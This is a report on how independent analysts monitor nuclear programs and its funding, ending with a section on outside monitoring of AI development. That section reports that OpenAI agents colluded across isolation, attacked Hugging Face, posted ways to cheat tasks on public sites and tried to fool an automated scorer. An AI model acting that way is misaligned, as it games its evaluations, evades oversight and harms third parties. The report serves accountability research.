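Former officials also understand procedure, so an ex-inspector can tell a reporter whether a three-month wait for access is routine or a sign that the state is stalling. An independent analyst who joins a government knows how easily outsiders can buy a satellite image and which parts of a secret assessment officials could support with public evidence.

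Trusted contacts may matter even more, though their effect is harder to measure. Tom Gray served on a missile submarine, studied in Monterey, and went to the IAEA on a professional placement that CNS's connections helped him get, according to Middlebury Institute's *From MIIS to IPSS & Beyond*. He also won an NNSA fellowship after a friend recommended it. He now leads that fellowship at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, so he helps choose the next fellows.

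Anderson, writing for the Middlebury Institute, reports William Potter's view that such ties also help diplomats from rival countries. Potter said that a leading Chinese specialist had taken his course, in which students act out NPT negotiations, and that the two could "speak frankly" as a result. He was describing his own students, and nobody has tested whether countries reach agreement more often when their diplomats trained together.

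### A lifelong duty to submit manuscripts

The US government requires anyone who has worked for the CIA or had access to sensitive compartmented information, the most closely held intelligence, to submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives. Other clearance holders must also keep secrets for life, but the rules on submitting manuscripts vary between agencies.

An author sends the draft to the agency, whose reviewers may consult other agencies before approving it or demanding cuts. The government can punish an author for skipping this step even if the work reveals nothing secret. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon in 1977 without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book. A federal appeals court upheld the review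 system again in 2021.

Review delays are a particular problem for analysts who work with new satellite images. The 38 North report on Yongbyon appeared on 21 November 2025, eight days after its latest image. If one of its writers had needed a review lasting 30 working days, a common target, the report could not have appeared before late December. Reviewers sometimes finish sooner, but former officials who want to comment on current events can't count on that.

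Approval before publication may not protect an author. In 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it, but officials later decided that it contained classified information. The laboratory laid him off in 2014, citing its budget, but Doyle called it retaliation. Because Doyle was an employee, the laboratory had more power over him than it would have had over someone who had left.

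Classified knowledge can also keep former officials from speaking publicly about the subjects they know best. If an analyst once saw a secret report on a tunnel and later finds the same tunnel in a commercial image, even a correct description based only on the image might appear to confirm the report. An amateur who has never held a clearance could publish the same description immediately.

### Shared assumptions and future employers

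Since 2008, Livermore and CNS have taught a short course in Monterey on safeguards policy and information analysis, with NNSA's support. In 2019, 37 students and young professionals from the United States and 12 other countries attended (Moore 2019, *International Nuclear Safeguards Policy and Information Analysis Course Held in Monterey*). The course gives newcomers a common vocabulary, but people who learn from the same teachers may overlook the same explanations. It could also spread the American government's ideas about which countries and activities deserve suspicion.

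People who have worked for the IAEA sometimes dispute its assessments. Robert Kelley, who had worked in American weapons laboratories and for the IAEA, publicly challenged the agency's suspicion that Iran had tested explosives in a steel chamber at Parchin. David Albright, who had never worked in a weapons laboratory, defended that suspicion. Kelley's technical experience gave him the confidence to disagree with the agency, and he no longer depended on it for a job.

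Younger analysts who may want government jobs have more to lose from foreign contacts and from discussing leaked documents. Applicants for an American security clearance must list close foreign contacts, so a student who talks regularly to Iranian or Russian researchers will have more to explain. In 2010 the careers office at Columbia University's school of international affairs warned students not to post links to leaked State Department cables because it might hurt their chances of a government job. A former student working at the State Department had suggested the warning. The school's dean soon confirmed that students were free to discuss the cables.

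Some analysts may also soften criticism of agencies they hope to join, but here too the evidence is anecdotal. An analyst who drops a finding leaves no publication to count, and few people would admit to it in an interview. Eveleth's and Lewis's careers suggest that prominent publications can help an analyst get official work. But their best-known findings were about China, and the American government was happy to see those exposed, so their careers are little evidence of what would happen to someone who revealed an American secret.

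### The Monterey degree changes hands

In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end all in-person degree programs in Monterey and two online ones. In April 2026 its leaders decided to end the remaining online degrees, according to the Middlebury Institute. The programs had run large deficits for several years. Higher Ed Dive reports that enrolment had fallen 23.5 percent in five years, to 526 students in autumn 2024.

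On 19 August 2026 Soka University of America (2026) announced that it would continue some degrees in Monterey, including the master's in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. Soka is a small university in southern California whose main funder is Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Monterey County Weekly's *Soka University announces plan to acquire Middlebury Institute* reported that the sale included the whole campus and was due to close in September. Soka will keep interpretation degrees in Chinese and Spanish but not those in Russian, Korean or Japanese. Nonproliferation students will still need a year of college-level language study before they start.

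The degree will survive, but there will be a gap between Middlebury's last graduates and Soka's first. Middlebury admitted its last students in spring 2026, and they must finish by summer 2027. Soka's first students start that autumn, so those who take the usual two years will graduate in 2029. In 2028, employers that recruit from Monterey will find few new graduates apart from students on shortened versions of the degree.

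Soka also still needs its accreditor's approval for the Monterey programs and permission to sponsor student visas there, according to Soka University of America's *Apply to the Monterey Institute*. More than 40 percent of Monterey's students come from abroad, so a visa delay could sharply reduce the first class. It would particularly affect the foreign students who might otherwise take their training home to ministries and research institutes.

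CNS is staying with Middlebury, but the degree that supplied its assistants will belong to Soka, so Soka's students will need an arrangement between the two universities to work at CNS. CNS can also draw on Middlebury undergraduates, who have worked for it remotely since 2020, according to James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Center for Nonproliferation Studies Opens Vermont Office* (2025), and can now work beside its staff in the new office. *CNS Summer Undergraduate Fellows Share Research with Longtime Supporters* (Toki, 2026) describes that summer's fellows presenting their own projects in Monterey.

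Monterey has also lost its best-known teacher of open-source analysis, Lewis. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation announced on 10 September 2026 that he had joined as a lecturer. He can also train students at Stanford, but it may take him years to rebuild a team like the one that worked on North Korea and China.

### A week of training in Washington

The Federation of American Scientists offers a much shorter route into the field. From 6 to 12 July 2025, it held its first bootcamp in open-source nuclear analysis for more than two dozen people from across the United States. The federation's *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* describes lessons on judging sources, recognising one's own biases and requesting government records. Participants also learned to use mapping software, flight trackers and Blender, a free 3D modelling program.

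At the end of the week they worked together on practical problems. They looked for signs of activity at China's nuclear test site, assessed whether the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine was operating, and judged how well a North Korean missile had performed in a test. They also modelled a North Korean stand for testing rocket motors and calculated how much plutonium a reactor could make.

The course is open to people who can't spend two years on a degree, and it doesn't depend on a government agency for teachers or money. But the Federation acknowledges that a newcomer can need years to become highly competent. A student can learn in a week how to measure a building, but needs long practice to recognise that it is the wrong kind of building for a nuclear site. The best teachers of that skill are usually specialists who have watched such sites for years.

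## Who pays for independent monitoring

Analysts need salaries during the years they spend learning the work. Private foundations provide much of the money for independent groups, and governments provide some of the rest. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put foundations' spending on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, using data for 2014 to 2020. The figure came from the database of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors that Alexandra Toma directed at the time.

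Most of this money goes to work other than monitoring, such as policy research, fellowships, campaigns and unofficial talks between rival countries. In three lists of grants that funders published in 2025 and 2026, projects that clearly involved open-source monitoring received 4 to 9 percent of the money. If the share was similar in earlier years, monitoring received roughly $2 million to $4 million of the $47 million.

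### What a small team costs

A team of three could follow a handful of sites for about $600,000 a year. The salaries in this sample budget come from two published sources. RAND's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* pays a one-year stipend of $137,000 to junior faculty and $110,000 to recent PhDs. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) gives $60,000 as an example annual salary for research staff, and limits indirect costs, such as rent and administration, to 15 percent. The other figures are assumptions, including image prices close to resellers' undiscounted rates for small orders.

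| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | Stipend for junior faculty | $137,000 |
| Second analyst | Stipend for a recent doctorate | $110,000 |
| Research assistant | Carnegie's example | $60,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | 25% of salaries | $77,000 |
| 100 archived images | $500 each | $50,000 |
| 20 newly ordered images | $3,000 each | $60,000 |
| Software, computers and travel | Assumed | $25,000 |
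| Indirect costs | 15% of the items above | $78,000 |
| **Total** | | **$597,000** |

Staff account for nearly two-thirds of the total and images for less than a fifth. If a satellite company donated all the images, the team would still need about $470,000. The 120 images come to just over two a week, compared with about eight a day for the IAEA. Under the limit on indirect costs, a university with real overheads of 40 percent would have to find another $130,000 a year to house this team. Even so, ten such teams would cost about $6 million, or 13 percent of what foundations were spending.

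### MacArthur's big bet

The MacArthur Foundation was one of the field's two largest private funders, along with the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* dates the foundation's work on global security to 1984. After the Cold War, MacArthur's grantees helped develop the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

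In 2015 the foundation concentrated much of its money on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a review halfway through. With the nuclear bet, it aimed to end the production and stockpiling of material for weapons. This was an ambitious goal for a private foundation, since only governments can shut down their enrichment and reprocessing plants.

A February 2021 evaluation of MacArthur's grant program found no way to reach its intermediate and long-term goals in the time available. Valerie Chang, who led the program, told Inside Philanthropy that the evidence showed no "line of sight to our ultimate Big Bet goal". She also said that grantees had produced credible policy proposals and kept communication open between governments. MacArthur announced that year that it would leave the field after a final "capstone" program of about $30 million.

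In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, complained that the foundation had set itself up to fail by choosing a problem that was bound to persist, then left because it persisted. He argued that every year without a nuclear disaster was a success for its grants. The foundation's target was a harsh test, but Krepon's is too easy to pass, because a year without nuclear war would count as a success whether or not the grants had helped. He also had a personal stake, and acknowledged that people like him could not have made careers in arms control without these foundations.

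About half the money in the MacArthur Foundation's main capstone grants, $12.8 million, went to ten "anchor" organisations. Early recipients included the Stimson Center, where 38 North is based, and the Middlebury Institute in Monterey. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation made its last nuclear grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people over 20 months. It rates the support for anchor organisations as "good progress", although fewer than half had found any replacement funding. Most worried about whether they could continue their usual work, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. A few grantees in another part of the program said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field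 were the first to leave, partly because money was short. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan its exit from the start.

### Did the field lose half its money?

Some observers said MacArthur's exit halved the field's funding, while Toma estimated a remaining gap of only $5 million a year. These accounts are easier to reconcile when the funding totals are separated by period. GiveWell's *Nuclear security* gives two older estimates. The 2020 figure is less reliable because it comes from a forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, which attributes it to the donors' database.

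| Period | Amount per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $35 million | US foundations |
| 2010–2012 | $31 million | All philanthropy, in a report for the Hewlett Foundation |
| 2014–2020 | $47 million | All philanthropy, on average |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | All philanthropy, in that year |
| 2014–2020 | $15 million | MacArthur alone, on average |
| 2015–2020 | About $17 million | MacArthur alone, from its own total of roughly $100 million |

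MacArthur's average of $15 million was 32 percent of the field's average. It was 45 percent of the 2020 total, so comparing the foundation's usual giving with that recent lean year would give a share close to half. According to the forecasting question, the 2018 total was $83.7 million, which would make MacArthur's average only 18 percent of it. Such swings are common in grant data when a funder records multi-year grants in the year it awards them.

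Toma was estimating the net change. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, so she subtracted that from MacArthur's $15 million to get a gap of $5 million. She expected the gap to open only after 2023, because MacArthur would still be giving about $10 million a year until then. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* says MacArthur's exit reduced total funding to about $30 million a year. That is close to $47 million minus MacArthur's share, with nothing added for Longview.

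The net figure is the better guide to the field's total budget, provided Longview gave what it expected to. But it is a poor guide to how individual organisations fared, because a group that lost a MacArthur grant was not guaranteed money from Longview. Toma pointed out that several of MacArthur's grantees had few other major funders, and she was highly confident that the field would lose many of its experts.

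Toma had reasons to encourage new donors. She led an association of funders, and Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* discloses that a fund it advised paid her association $2,000 for the analysis. These incentives make her relatively small estimate of the gap more credible, since a larger one would have made a stronger case for new donations. However, she could not have foreseen that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would collapse five months later and bring down a new foundation that had planned to fund work on catastrophic risks.

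### The consortium of 2025

In April 2025 Carnegie announced a joint fund with Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. The fund would provide up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie and some from an anonymous donor, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the group would distribute the money over two years. That is up to about $5 million a year, the same as Toma's gap, but Carnegie and Longview were already funding the field, so some of the money may not have been additional.

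Nearly 500 applicants answered the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' first call for proposals, and 12 received grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the grants, which total $5.44 million. Axios had expected each grant to be at least about $500,000, but nine of the 12 were smaller.

On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced 20 grants. Eight of these, worth about $3 million, were Carnegie's contributions to the consortium's projects and are included in both announcements' totals. The two announcements total about $10.7 million when that money is counted only once.

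Carnegie says it is now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given about $180 million since 1983, or a little over $4 million a year on average. MacArthur gave roughly $100 million in six years.

### How much reaches the people watching

Only one of the consortium's 12 awards was clearly for open-source monitoring, a $473,500 grant to the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London to estimate the size of China's nuclear program. Carnegie's part was $300,000, for work on China's stocks of bomb material and its weapons potential. Earlier estimates of this kind helped analysts refute the 2011 claim that China had 3,000 warheads.

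The third list is in *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025), the annual report of Ploughshares, a San Francisco foundation that raises money from donors and passes much of it on. In the year to June 2025, Ploughshares gave $45,000 for Jeffrey Lewis's work on North Korea and China, and $90,000 to the Federation of American Scientists for its analysis of the world's nuclear weapons and related publicity.

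| Funder | Total grants | Clearly for open-source monitoring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium, January 2026 | $5.44 million | $473,500 | 8.7% |
| Carnegie, January 2026 | $8.2 million | $300,000 | 3.7% |
| Ploughshares, year to June 2025 | $2.82 million | $135,000 | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures. Carnegie also gave Princeton $800,000 for independent scientific research and training, some of which may support monitoring. A broader definition of monitoring would include the consortium's $600,000 for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of how to verify the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. But institutes with skilled image analysts also get money for different work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, where Sam Lair spotted the new hall at Yongbyon, received $275,000 to work with the Middlebury Institute on modeling nuclear escalation in orbit.

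The grants are also small compared with the cost of a team. Lewis's $45,000 would pay the research assistant in the sample budget for nine months, not counting benefits, and would leave nothing for images. Ploughshares has less to give. Its grants fell from $4.1 million to $2.8 million in a year, and it spent $2.4 million more than it took in.

The consortium's second call, in April 2026, was more promising for monitoring. It named verification and monitoring as one of three focus areas and gave innovative uses of open-source data as an example. Applicants could ask for $50,000 to $1 million over two or three years. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation says in *GCF joins consortium to reduce nuclear dangers* that it will help fund this second round. The consortium expected to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter.

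But the rules suit new projects better than routine observation. Applicants may build on existing work, but must offer "a meaningful advance in scope, reach, or approach". They must also name the decision-makers they hope to influence, because the consortium does not consider publication enough on its own. 38 North needed years of images of the same outlet to interpret the cooling water at Yongbyon, but an applicant proposing to watch it for three more years would have trouble explaining what was new.

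### Governments and image companies

Governments usually pay outside groups for particular services. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, supports the safeguards course that CNS teaches with Livermore. Austria's foreign ministry established the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in 2010, and CNS runs it. The European Union has funded a network of nonproliferation research institutes since about 2010. South Korea paid for most of the US-Korea Institute's work, and 38 North began at the institute.

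Money can be hard to trace to a particular team. Grants for CNS go to its parent college, so Ploughshares lists Lewis's grant under "President and Fellows of Middlebury College". Even a well-known research centre may depend on finances it does not control. Middlebury's deficits, for example, led it to end the Monterey degrees.

American government funding became less reliable in 2025. The Trump administration stopped funding a Yale University team that used satellite images to document Russian abuses in Ukraine. It also cut most of the staff of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank whose history project published declassified documents about nuclear programs. The Pentagon ended its main program of social science research. These cuts mostly affected work related to nuclear monitoring rather than the monitoring itself, and CNS, 38 North and the Institute for Science and International Security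 all continued publishing in 2026. Still, the cuts show that a government can quickly end outside research for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Satellite companies also subsidize monitoring by providing free or discounted images. In the sample budget, free images would save about $126,000 a year, including related indirect costs. Companies can withdraw that help, and paying customers can lose access too, as happened when Planet restricted Middle East images in 2026.

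### Do funders shape the findings?

The clearest documented case of pressure involved the US-Korea Institute, the original home of 38 North. In 2018 South Korea stopped funding the institute, which it had given about $1.8 million a year through a state research body. The institute's chairman, the former American negotiator Robert Gallucci, said Seoul had tried to have the institute's director replaced and its host university had refused. South Korean officials said they were concerned about the institute's accounting. The institute closed, but 38 North had separate funding and moved to Stimson.

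The dispute was about who ran the institute. There is no public evidence that South Korea demanded changes to an analysis of a satellite image. But the dispute shows that a funder with a political interest may try to influence staffing, and that a second source of money can keep a project going when the first stops.

Ploughshares differs because it openly campaigns for particular policies. It funds both analysts who study nuclear sites and groups that lobby for diplomacy with Iran. Samara Dun, now its executive director, recalls in the annual report that its grantees worked in "unprecedented coordination" on the campaign for the Iran nuclear agreement. In 2016 Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Obama, told the *New York Times Magazine* that the White House had used outside groups, including Ploughshares, to carry its message about the agreement. Rhodes now sits on the Ploughshares board,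 as does Scott Sagan, who co-directs the Stanford centre that Lewis joined in 2026.

These links are evidence of a small field whose members know one another and often agree, but they don't show that anyone altered a finding. Some of the best-known findings were awkward for foundations that favour arms control. CNS and the Federation of American Scientists, which have both received Ploughshares money, revealed China's silo fields, and US Strategic Command cited the discoveries to support its warnings.

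Funders have a more obvious effect on which subjects get studied. Founders Pledge argues that donors neglect ways to limit a nuclear war after the first weapon explodes. The consortium's two largest awards, worth $1.33 million together, went to projects on managing escalation and on restoring deterrence after it fails. Founders Pledge is not listed as a funder of either project, but the awards suggest that the consortium's members share some of its priorities, and applicants can see which proposals get funded.

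Some grants also support monitoring of America's own nuclear weapons work, which complicates the criticism that money always directs attention towards America's rivals. Ploughshares gave $140,000 to two local groups that monitor the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, slightly more than it gave Lewis and the Federation combined. The local groups' work is closer to Rotblat's idea of citizens watching their own government.

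Several safeguards limit what a single funder can do. Eleven of the consortium's 12 projects have more than one backer, and a member can fund a project without unanimous agreement. The consortium may send full proposals to outside experts. Long grants for general expenses give an institute more freedom than money for one report, which is partly why MacArthur's grantees valued its support highly. These safeguards don't protect a group from losing all its funders at once if they share the same views or turn to another cause.

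Public grant lists help readers look for conflicts of interest, but they can be incomplete. Ten of the 12 awards, including VERTIC's award to study China, list "Other Funder(s)" without identifying them. Carnegie provided $300,000 of VERTIC's $473,500, and the rest came from Longview and one or more unnamed donors. If VERTIC publishes its sources and calculations, readers will be able to check its estimate, but they still won't know whether the unnamed donors had an interest in the result.

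## How outsiders monitor AI development today

The satellite images that nuclear analysts buy can also show AI data centres, the buildings where companies train and run their models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting it as it processes vast amounts of text and other data. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. Researchers have proposed treaties to limit training, but none is in force, so no inspector has a treaty right to enter the buildings. In late 2026, outsiders were learning about AI development by measuring data centres, hearing from employees, comparing companies' promises with their conduct, and going inside when a company let them.

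### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes estimates for the world's largest data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers start with news reports, company announcements and free Sentinel-2 satellite images, then buy sharper ones. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. While looking for one of Meta's sites, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

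Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate how much computing a building can support from its cooling equipment. Nuclear analysts use the fans on a reactor's cooling tower in much the same way. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and size and the number and width of its fans. The researchers multiply this by the number of units, then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity of its computing equipment.

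At a Google building in Omaha, for example, outside analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may also include the site plan and the owner's name. But companies change their plans, and some large sites have much less backup power than they would need at full load. Epoch therefore compares several sources where it can. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

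Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 500 megawatts could easily have 360 or 700. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, its cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch had used the same figures to adjust the model.

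Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch cannot use the model on them.

By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, but Epoch's *AI data centers* also includes a study of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which put its computing capacity at 7 percent of that of the largest American site.

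The Federation of American Scientists, whose analysts found one of China's silo fields, has also studied AI data centres. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its calculations but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies.

### How much training could Colossus 2 do?

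In August 2026 Epoch put the IT power of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns the chips. Two formulas turn the power figure into an estimate of compute, the quantity of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP):

Chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment

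Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The power per chip comes from a SpaceX stock filing that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes. The filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia chips using 210 megawatts, another 110,000 using 220, and at least 220,000 more using over 400. These total at least 440,000 chips and 830 megawatts, or about 1,890 watts for each chip and its share of the server. Epoch's standard allowance of 14 percent for other computing equipment raises the total to 946 megawatts, or about 2,150 watts per chip.

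Dividing 946 megawatts by 2,150 watts per chip gives 440,000 chips, but this only reproduces the number in the filing. Satellite images provide a separate check. Epoch calculates that the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts, enough for about 395,000 chips. Cleanview, which also tracks the site, estimates roughly 550,000.

Epoch puts the site's peak speed at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Training runs fall well short of this peak because chips have to wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. The table assumes it is 20 to 40 percent, since nobody outside the company can measure it. The low and high chip counts apply Epoch's factor of 1.4. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds.

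| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 314,000 | 440,000 | 616,000 |
| Peak operations per second, per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Compute in 90 days | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

All three estimates assume that every chip at the site spent 90 days training one model. Images cannot confirm this, because chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that a data centre can run many jobs at once or serve several users. It lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Cursor (which makes programming software) as users of Colossus 2. measuredai reports in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Cursor did part of the training of its Composer model there. If a run used only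 a tenth of the chips, the site would look the same from above, but the middle estimate would fall to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

More frequent pictures would not solve this. California's law on advanced AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the middle estimate, the whole site could perform that many in about 42 hours without any change to the building. The company using a site can also change without any visible sign. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of the older Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

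The figure for Colossus 2 also soon went out of date. Epoch AI still listed 946 megawatts on 27 November, but 1,246 three days later. With the larger number of chips, the middle estimate for 90 days would be about 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellite images can reveal growth on this scale, but only SpaceXAI and its customers could disclose what they were training and what the finished models could do.

### What employees may report

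Some employees know what their company is training and how it tests the results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act.

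The danger has to arise from a "catastrophic risk", which under the Act must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports without identifying anyone. Engineers in other jobs rely mainly on an older California law that protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, which is of little use if a dangerous activity is legal.

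The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. They can report to national authorities or to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities fail to act in time. It would probably give less protection to an employee in San Francisco, since European authorities cannot easily make an American company give someone their job back.

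US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let employees and contractors complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department took too long. Congress had not passed it by the start of 2026. That October, Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC report, still described an industry without a federal push for regulation. Rotblat wanted reporting to be a duty, but neither the bill nor the laws in force would make it one.

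Insiders have already exposed some company secrets. In May 2024, the public learned from former OpenAI employees and leaked documents that people leaving the company risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Satellite images and published policies would not have revealed this condition, which OpenAI dropped within days.

A dispute in October 2026 concerned OpenAI's dismissal of three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. California's new law does not clearly cover such disclosures, because its list of protected recipients does not include independent evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute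 without the company's records, and they cannot know how many other employees kept quiet.

### Comparing promises with conduct

Several groups compare what AI companies have promised with what they do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an index in which experts grade the leading companies. In July 2025, none received better than a C+. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire. OpenAI answered that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Readers can compare such answers with what the testers publish, but they have much less to compare if a company doesn't answer or the testers aren't allowed to publish.

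Other trackers focus on one company. When OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that its nonprofit parent would keep control over safety decisions. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) has been checking whether OpenAI keeps those commitments. It used them to assess an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The campaign argues that the nonprofit is accountable for how OpenAI's staff tested and supervised the agents, but it could judge OpenAI's compliance only from public information.

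Outsiders have also found evidence of AI activity that a company had not disclosed. In late August 2026 Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The Next Web reports that they found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language site for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents, which had been using the site to exchange ways of cheating on tasks. The activity dated from May, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks without making it public. Fortune (2026) reports that other researchers found close to 30 edits on a chemistry site built by a high school teacher.

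Von Arx and Slade Byrd's search of public material, which they made without a tip, is probably the closest counterpart in AI to the work of independent nuclear analysts. But such searches can find only what AI agents leave on public pages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Only OpenAI could have disclosed how many incidents stayed on its own computers and what its staff knew about them at the time.

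### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited them back twice to look at more data, for six days in total. They took no payment from the company.

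For their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI containing the agents' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved.

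OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

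Despite these limits, the public learned that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer judged their work so they could fool it.

The researchers also tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Like the IAEA's search for undeclared material, this test checked for completeness, but it covered only one board and the dates OpenAI had chosen.

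The researchers had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several mistakes and expected that others remained. They could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific case of it.

METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigation would include tracing bad behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether OpenAI's fixes addressed the cause. Only OpenAI had the records needed to do that.

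### Evaluators with a desk

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it could not publish all information relevant to safety because some would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could examine this information and publish their conclusions.

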